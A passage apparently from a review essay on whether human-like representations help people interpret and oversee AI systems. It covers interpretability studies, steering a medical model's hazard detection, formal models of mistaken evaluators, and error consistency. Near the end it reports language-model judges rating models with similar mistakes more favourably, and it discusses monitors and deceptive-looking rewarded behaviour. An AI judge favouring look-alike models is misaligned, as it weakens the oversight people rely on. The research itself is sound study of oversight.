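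They also conclude that task performance and interpretability are unrelated. Their data cannot establish this, since the correlations between interpretability and performance on classification and outlining are all negative, and some are fairly large. A moderate trade-off would produce similar correlations in a sample of six.

Focal activation means that a feature fires in a small part of the image instead of all over it. The researchers measured it with

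*H* = (√*n* − ‖*x*‖₁ / ‖*x*‖₂) / (√*n* − 1)

where *n* is the number of pixels in the heat map, ‖*x*‖₁ is the sum of their values and ‖*x*‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. For a map of four pixels, *H* is 0 for the values (1, 1, 1, 1), 0.6 for (3, 4, 0, 0) and 1 for (1, 0, 0, 0). A focal feature gives people something definite to point at and name, such as an animal's eye. DINOv3's training encourages local features, and people understood it better than DINOv2 on all three measures.

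### How far six networks support the link

The correlation with coarse-grained agreement is the best direct evidence that human-like similarity makes a network easier to understand, but it is fragile. Colin and colleagues tested at least 33 correlations, and the three involving THINGS have *p*-values of 0.03 to 0.04. One or two such results would be expected by chance. The three results are also not independent, because pointing, plausibility and agreement correlate with one another at 0.80 or more.

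The paper calls its coefficients Spearman correlations, but 0.84 and 0.85 are probably Pearson correlations. With six networks and no ties, a Spearman correlation can be 0.83 or 0.89 but nothing in between. A Spearman correlation of 0.83 would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.058).

The result is also hard to reconcile with the AligNet study. In that study, the original ViT-B agreed with people on coarse-grained triplets far less often than DINOv2 did, whereas here it ranked above DINOv2 on interpretability. A correlation of 0.71 on the same judgments would have been impossible with those scores. The two groups probably used different versions of the networks or read out their representations differently. An overseer therefore cannot judge how human-like a network's representation is from its name alone.

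The SAEs may account for part of the ranking. They reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations of ViT-S and ViT-B, and 90% for SigLIP. Better reconstruction went with lower scores, so Colin and colleagues argue that it cannot explain the lead of the supervised networks. The published figures give a correlation of about −0.94 between the share of variation reproduced and plausibility, which is as strong as almost any other correlation in the table. This may be because the SAE left out the parts of ViT-B that people would have found hardest to understand, but captured the corresponding parts of SigLIP.

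Two further checks had mixed results. The researchers trained a second SAE for each network from a different random start, and it reproduced between 50% and 84% of the features. Using only the reproduced features changed the pointing scores by at most 3.3 points. When the researchers scored the same clicks against heat maps made by another method, the networks ranked in broadly the same order, but ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4.

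Focal activation is the stronger predictor, but six networks are too few to separate it from coarse-grained agreement. Nobody changed a network's alignment to see whether people then understood it better. Running both tasks on a network before and after AligNet training, with UnaligNet as the control, would be a much stronger test. Colin and colleagues recommend human odd-one-out judgments as a promising training signal, but they caution that a network with understandable features may still behave unpredictably.

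### Dimensions that many networks share

A study of far more networks makes the link more plausible. For their 162 vision networks, Mahner and colleagues used 22,248 THINGS photographs, 12 of each object. They computed the similarity of every two photographs *i* and *j* in each network,

*S*ᵢⱼ = exp(−‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

and then looked for a table *W* with 50 columns and no negative entries such that *S* ≈ *WW*ᵀ. The columns are the dimensions, as in SPoSE.

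The dimensions of each pair of networks were matched one to one. A dimension's universality is its average squared cosine with its matches in the other 161 networks, corrected for chance. Universality scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, compared with about 0.84 for repeated runs on a single network.

Online participants then examined 1,059 representative dimensions. For each, they looked at the 64 photographs with the highest values and decided whether these shared an object or concept, a visual appearance, both or neither. The majority answered "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions, but for 4% of the most universal ones. Most of the other dimensions in the most universal group involved a shared concept.

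The universal dimensions were also more human-like. The more universal half of a network's dimensions predicted people's odd-one-out choices with 42% accuracy, and the other half with 37%, where chance accuracy is 33%. Across the 162 networks, average universality correlated at 0.76 with accuracy in predicting these choices. Average universality was unrelated to ImageNet accuracy or network size, which fits poorly with the hypothesis that networks converge as they become more capable.

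AligNet training made most networks' dimensions more universal, which suggests that the trained networks have more dimensions that people can name. This is only an inference from correlations, because participants did not rate those networks.

Anyone overseeing a network has reason to worry about the dimensions that people couldn't name. Removing one of them damaged the reconstruction of the network's similarities about as much as removing a universal one, since universality and the size of the loss correlated at only 0.01. Someone who studied only the readable dimensions would miss much of what makes the network represent two pictures as similar. Some of the unnamed dimensions may be subtle textures that the participants overlooked, and better tools might make those readable.

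### Matching networks concept by concept

RSA and CKA compare whole representations and don't show which features two systems have in common. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, compare individual features instead. They train one SAE per network in such a way that, say, feature 12 should mean the same thing in both. If *E* is an SAE's encoder, *D* its decoder, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ the two networks' activations for one image, there are two things to ask for:

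Translation: *D*₂(*E*₁(*x*₁)) ≈ *x*₂

Concept consistency: *E*₁(*x*₁) ≈ *E*₂(*x*₂)

Translation means that the first network's features are enough to reconstruct the second network's activations. Consistency means that the same features are active in both. In theory, under certain conditions, each implies the other. But with a ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP, training for translation gave scores of 0.73 on translation and 0.22 on consistency, while training for consistency gave 0.14 on translation and 0.60 on consistency. So even when one network's activations can be converted into another's, their features may not correspond, and a person who had learned to read the first network's features could easily misread the second's.

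The scores depend on whether a feature has the same role in both networks. The researchers build a simple classifier from a few features of one network, then apply it to the same-numbered features of the other. If the classifier still works, those features count as aligned.

Eight colleagues and relatives of the researchers checked this measure in 2,063 trials. In each trial, they saw the images that most activated a feature in one network, then chose which of two other sets of images was more similar. One set came from the feature with the same number in another network, and the other came from a random feature. They picked the feature with the same number 51.7% of the time when the SAEs were trained without alignment. After alignment, they picked it 58.6% of the time for features with low scores and 66.5% of the time for features with high scores.

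The order is right, and the difference between low and high scores is statistically reliable. But if people guess whenever they see no match, an accuracy of 66.5% means they saw one in only about a third of the trials, even for features on which the transferred classifier was more than 90% accurate. The experiment also compares networks with each other, and two networks could share a concept that no person has.

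### Reading a representation without being able to correct the model

Even a very readable representation may not let people fix a model's mistakes. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 400 short patient cases. Physicians had judged 144 of them hazardous, for instance because of a drug interaction or an obstetric emergency. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small open-weight language model, identified 65 of these hazards (45%) in its answers.

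The researchers also trained a linear classifier to separate hazardous from benign cases using the model's activations. It scored 0.982, meaning it would rate a random hazardous case above a random benign one 98.2% of the time. They describe the difference between 98% and 45% as a 53-percentage-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

That figure exaggerates the gap. It subtracts a detection rate from a measure of ranking, which are different quantities. The researchers also classified the answers by searching for keywords, and a refined search raised detection from 45% to 73%. The cases came from different sources too: physicians wrote 132 of the hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 benign ones were real patient messages. A classifier that recognised only which collection a case came from would score about 0.83. Still, 0.982 is well above that, so the activations probably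 did contain information about hazards that the model did not use in its answers.

Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the missed hazards by changing activations while the model was answering. For one method they used a second model, Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that a person can reset. For Qwen, they raised the 20 SAE features most associated with hazards. They also subtracted the average activation for missed hazards from that for detected ones, rescaled the difference to a direction *v* of length 1, and added it to the model's activation *h*:

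*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The table gives the results at the setting that worked best for each method.

| Change | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset concepts linked to the hazard | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Reset random concepts | Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Raise 20 hazard features | Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Add *v* at layer 22, α = 5 | Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
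| Add *v* at layer 23, α = 10 | Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Steerling-8B's concepts have names that anyone can read, but resetting the relevant concepts did no better than resetting random ones. Adding the direction *v* helped most, but it left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. At a strength of α = 1, adding *v* corrected five cases and made five others wrong, and a random direction did about as well. The comparison counts only hazardous cases, so the stronger settings may also have produced more false alarms.

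The failure of the SAE features is limited evidence, because a better SAE might have isolated features that control the answer. Basu and colleagues trained theirs on only the 400 cases, and it was hardly sparse, using an average of 1,455 features for each piece of text, compared with 38 per image patch in the study by Colin and colleagues. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. They tested two small models on one task and did not retrain either, so other models or methods might do better.

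The experiment nevertheless separates two of the abilities that make up oversight, because knowing which activations go with a hazard gave the researchers some understanding of the model but no dependable way to correct it. They propose using the classifier as a separate monitor that refers suspicious cases to a person. This could help the person catch errors without changing the model, though a monitor trained on physicians' judgments may well miss the hazards that physicians tend to miss.

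## How much an overseer must share with the system: formal accounts and shared errors

A person needs some concepts in common with a system to understand it, but sharing too much can do harm, because she can catch its errors only if she is right where it is wrong. Two theoretical papers work out what understanding and correction require, and neither includes a matching representational geometry. Research on shared errors suggests how a very close match could weaken oversight.

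### Giving human names to a machine's variables

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) treats interpretability as a machine's ability to communicate with a particular person. A doctor may need the word "intraepithelial" in an explanation, but her patient would find the word meaningless, so the same representation can be interpretable to one and not the other.

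Their test is whether a person can transfer the names of her own concepts to the machine's variables. Imagine that she has a knob for each concept and a display of the variables. If she turns the knob for redness and one number responds, she can call that number "redness". Formally, the variables she is meant to understand are aligned with her concepts if each variable *M*ⱼ can be written as

*M*ⱼ = μⱼ(*H*_π(j), *N*ⱼ)

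where *H*_π(j) is the one concept that belongs to variable *j* and *N*ⱼ is random noise. Every concept must have at least one variable, and two further conditions apply. As long as the variable's own concept stays fixed, changing the others must not affect it. And as the concept increases, the variable must on average only rise or only fall.

Suppose a person describes apples by redness *r* and size *s*, each from 0 to 10. A machine whose variables are *r* and 10 − *s* is aligned with her because increasing either redness or size changes only one machine variable, and always in the same direction. A machine whose variables are *r* + *s* and *r* − *s* is not aligned with her, because increasing redness changes both. The requirement of a consistent direction also rules out a variable that responds only to redness but is 5 for pale apples, 1 for pink ones and 8 for red ones. She could work out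 that the variable depended on redness, but not whether an increase in it meant a redder or a paler apple.

The definition is causal because turning a knob is an intervention. In ordinary photographs the redder apples may also be larger, so a variable that tracks only size would rise with redness. Changing an apple's colour without changing its size would leave that variable unchanged, which shows that it doesn't track redness.

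The same test exposes a fault called concept leakage. In one of the paper's examples, a network learns from labelled pictures to report a figure's shape and size. A second program receives only those two reports, yet can predict better than chance which corner the figure is near. Someone who read that a decision depended on "shape" would not suspect that position had also affected it. Marconato and colleagues prove that aligned variables cannot leak like this.

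Alignment also reduces the number of labelled examples a person needs to name what a representation encodes. With ten independent yes-or-no concepts, they might need up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 examples to work out how a tangled representation relates to the concepts, but only about ten for an aligned one, because varying each concept once is enough.

Marconato and colleagues hold that even perfect alignment is not sufficient for communication. A person may still misread an explanation through inattention, confusion or too much information. The explanation may also use her concepts rather than the ones the model used. She may also mispredict what happens when she changes the machine's variables instead of the world. For example, she knows that heating metal changes its colour, but a machine could track both temperature and colour correctly without linking them internally. If she corrected its temperature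 variable upward, its colour variable would stay the same, which could surprise her even if she had read both variables correctly.

Alignment also does not have to be perfect. People communicate well despite small differences in what they mean by a word, and only the concepts they use with each other need to match. If a program sorts apples into ripe and unripe, its user needs to share its concept of red, but it hardly matters whether they share a concept of a blue apple.

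All of this is theory, and the requirement that variables only rise or only fall is a cautious guess about what people can follow. Marconato and colleagues say that user studies would be needed to determine whether people can follow more complicated relationships. Experiments that ask people to point at or describe a network's features come closer to testing this.

### Reading the feedback of a mistaken evaluator

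Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, consider a person who rates an AI system's behaviour but sometimes misunderstands what it has done. In an early experiment, developers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it, so their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour. A developer who knew that the evaluators believed they had seen a grasp could credit their approval to grasping instead.

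The paper's belief model has four parts: the features the person cares about, the strength of each feature in what the AI actually did (λ), the strength she believes it has (ε), and any prior knowledge of what she could value. If *R*ₖ is how much she values feature *k*, then

true value = Σ λₖ*R*ₖ

her rating = Σ εₖ*R*ₖ

The developer knows the ratings and the belief model, and wants to recover the true values.

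One of the paper's examples is computer code with four relevant features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Suppose the evaluator values them at −5, −2, 1 and 3 (invented numbers), and the developer does not know these values. The table lists feature strengths in the same order as above.

| Code block | Actual features | Features she believes it has | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
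| A | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 4 |
| C | 0, 3, 0, 2 | 0, 3, 0, 2 | 0 |
| D | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 3 |
| E | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | −2 |

She overlooks the vulnerability in D. If the developer has only blocks A to D and assumes that she understood them all, the ratings of A and C imply that validity is worth 3 and a syntax error −2. Her rating of 3 for D then implies that a vulnerability is worth 0, so the developer would train the system to treat vulnerabilities as harmless. With the belief model, the developer learns that the ratings contain no information about vulnerabilities, because she never believed she was looking at one.

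Block E resolves this because she notices the vulnerability there. From her rating of −2, the developer can work out that she values the vulnerability at −5. This means D is also worth −2, although she rated it 3 and never found her mistake.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if every set of values that fits the ratings gives the same true value for everything the AI could do. This holds whenever the actual features of each behaviour are a weighted sum of feature combinations the overseer has at some point believed she saw. In practice, she can often miss a kind of harm, as long as she sometimes recognises it. Prior knowledge can fill some gaps. In an example about children's stories, a developer needs one fewer rating if they already know that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons, and vice versa.

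This approach is weak because it requires the developer to know so much. To fill in the row for D, someone must know both that the code has a vulnerability and that the evaluator missed it, and a developer who knew this might simply tell her. The paper proposes replacing the exact belief model with a broader one that covers it. A model covers the true one if, for any values the evaluator might have, it can reproduce both her ratings and the true values they imply. If the covering model is also complete, the developer can recover the true values without writing down the evaluator's concepts.

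A linear translation from the broader model's features to the person's is enough for covering if it works for both the actual features and her beliefs. The second requirement is hard to meet. For block D, the translation must show a vulnerability when applied to the description of what the code contains, and none when applied to the description of what she thinks it contains.

Lang and Forré propose using a capable AI model's activations for the first description. For the second, they would use either the same model, prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier, less capable version. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and have not tested it. A prompt might change the model's answers without changing its activations. They cite the finding that Centaur's activations predict brain activity as a more hopeful sign, though much of that result may come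 from predicting key presses.

### Containing concepts without matching distances

Covering requires a system to contain a person's concepts, meaning that someone could recover them by a linear translation. The system need not place things at the same distances from one another as the person does. The apple example shows how much covering and matching distances can differ, and how both differ from having a variable for each concept. In the last row, *t* is a property that the person does not notice.

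| The machine's variables | Contains both concepts | Has a variable for each concept | Same geometry as the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r*, 10 − *s* | yes | yes | yes |
| *r* + *s*, *r* − *s* | yes | no | yes |
| 100*r*, *s* | yes | yes | no |
| *r*, *s*, 100*t* | yes | yes | no |

The machine in the second row makes every distance between two apples √2 times the person's, so linear CKA, and RSA with Euclidean distances, would give it a perfect score. Yet she could not name either of its variables. The last machine would score badly because *t* dominates its distances, although she could read redness and size directly from it.

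A perfect match in geometry guarantees that the concepts are there, because one set of points is then a rotated, shifted or rescaled copy of the other. They may still be absent when the match is nearly perfect, since the score hardly changes when a weakly encoded concept is missing. Linear probing tests for covering more directly than a zero-shot score does, because covering requires only a linear translation.

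However, feedback can be ambiguous when the model contains more than the person's concepts. In another of the paper's examples, a hand moves around a two-by-two grid and should press a button. The evaluator watches from below, so she cannot tell the upper row from the lower, and she doesn't care whether the scene is mirrored. A model with a separate entry for every arrangement covers her concepts, but it also allows pressing to be worth +1 in one arrangement and −1 in its mirror image. Because the two look the same to her, these values cancel out in her ratings, and no amount of feedback can rule them out. The ambiguity disappears only when the developer requires mirrored arrangements to have equal value.

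Geometry also matters more when feedback is scarce. The theory assumes exact ratings of enough different behaviours. With only a few noisy ratings, a learner has to guess which cases are alike, which is why human-like similarities helped the simulated agents in the value-learning experiments. A concept that barely affects the activations may be recoverable in principle, but recovering it may take many more corrections.

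### Why shared errors are hard to catch

Suppose a system and its reviewer are each wrong on 10 cases in 100, and the reviewer catches a mistake whenever she would have judged the case correctly herself. If their errors are independent, she will on average be wrong about one of the system's ten mistakes and catch the other nine. If they give the same wrong answers on the same ten cases, she will catch none. Her accuracy is 90% in both cases, so accuracy alone does not determine how many of the system's mistakes she will catch.

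Error consistency measures this overlap. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced it for comparing people with vision networks in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), using a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

*c*_obs is the share of cases on which two judges are both right or both wrong. *c*_exp is the share expected by chance given their accuracies. When each has an accuracy of 0.9, *c*_exp is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Subtracting *c*_exp matters because two accurate judges will both be right most of the time, whatever their methods.

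| Mistakes in common | *c*_obs | κ | System's mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.11 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 7 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For this pair, the reviewer catches 9(1 − κ) of the ten mistakes. The relationship changes when their accuracies differ. Suppose the system is wrong on only two cases, and the reviewer makes the same two mistakes and eight others. Then κ is only about 0.31, but she catches neither of the system's errors and objects to eight of its correct answers. A low κ therefore doesn't guarantee that a person can supervise a system more accurate than she is.

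### How human and network errors compare

Vision networks generally share fewer errors with people than people share with one another. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) confirmed this for 52 networks by computing the margins of error that earlier comparisons had left out. The margins for individual networks often overlapped, so ranking networks by κ may be unreliable.

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) distorted photographs in six unusual ways, such as rebuilding them as mosaics of other pictures or covering them with stickers. They compared 58 vision networks with 19 people, who made 11,400 judgments in a laboratory. The best networks matched or beat the best people, but κ between people and networks ranged only from about 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues conclude that the networks succeed by strategies that people don't use. That is plausible, but *Quantifying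 task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* finds that differences in accuracy account for at least part of the low consistency reported between people and networks.

Blurring a network's input can make its errors more like people's. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the test images for a version of CLIP, without changing its parameters, while people saw the sharp originals. The network's κ with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, above the previous record of 0.31, and this halved the remaining gap to the consistency between people. Wolff and colleagues argue that the blur removed fine detail that people can hardly use when a picture appears for a fifth of a second, as it did in these experiments. A reviewer with time to look closely might use that detail, so she might not share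 the errors that people make at a glance.

Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes that ten people had already tried to identify. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people. For most of these, the typical κ between model and person was well below the κ between two people, but four, led by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded it. The exact ranking of the models is uncertain with so few images, but the results show that a highly accurate model can still fail where people fail.

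Athreya and Malladi also gave the models three other tasks, including odd-one-out choices from THINGS. Models that agreed with people on one task often did not on another, with rank correlations between tasks of 0.15 to 0.62. A model's odd-one-out score is therefore a poor guide to how closely it will match people at recognising silhouettes.

Two systems with similar geometry can make different errors because errors also depend on where each system draws its decision boundary. Suppose a person and a network both arrange ten mushrooms along the same line, and only the first five are edible. The person draws the boundary after the fourth mushroom and wrongly rejects the fifth, while the network draws it after the sixth and wrongly accepts the sixth. Their geometries are identical, but they have no error in common, so the person would catch the network's dangerous mistake. Conversely, two systems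 with different geometries could make the same mistake because they learned from the same faulty field guide.

Shared geometry is riskier when the overseer and the system also learn from the same examples. If both judge a new mushroom by the most similar one they have seen, they will generalize in the same way and make the same errors. Comparing a network's errors with people's before and after AligNet training would show how much this matters in practice.

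### When models judge models

The most direct evidence that similarity can weaken a reviewer comes from language models that check other language models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, first changed the measure. Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even when the answers differ, but a reviewer with a different wrong answer would at least notice a conflict. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), keeps the formula for κ but uses the probability that both models pick the same option:

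*c*_obs = average over questions of Σ *p*₁(option) *p*₂(option)

If two models answer 100 four-option questions and both get the same 10 wrong, but never choose the same wrong answer, their error consistency is 1 and their CAPA is about 0.46.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to difficult questions, marking each answer right or wrong without seeing the solution. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the accuracy of the model being judged. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

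Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, a stronger model also gained more from training on a weaker model's labels when the two made different mistakes. The correlation between the similarity of their mistakes and the gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the gap in accuracy. This is compatible with the finding that teachers do better when they share a student's representation, because a teacher can arrange the cases as the student does and still know things the student doesn't.

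Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. If this continues, using a second model to check the first will become a less independent test just as people come to rely on it more. The evidence comes from multiple-choice tests of models that are now old. It is also correlational, since nobody made a model less similar to the model judging it to see whether its scores changed.

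No person judged answers in these experiments, so they do not measure how well people catch the errors of human-like systems. The arithmetic of shared errors applies to any reviewer, and a person who doesn't know the solution may well accept a wrong answer because she would have given it herself. But she may also run the code, look up the drug or ask a colleague, and so catch mistakes she would have made. The trend toward similar mistakes among models applies least to human reviewers, because models can become more like one another without becoming more like people.
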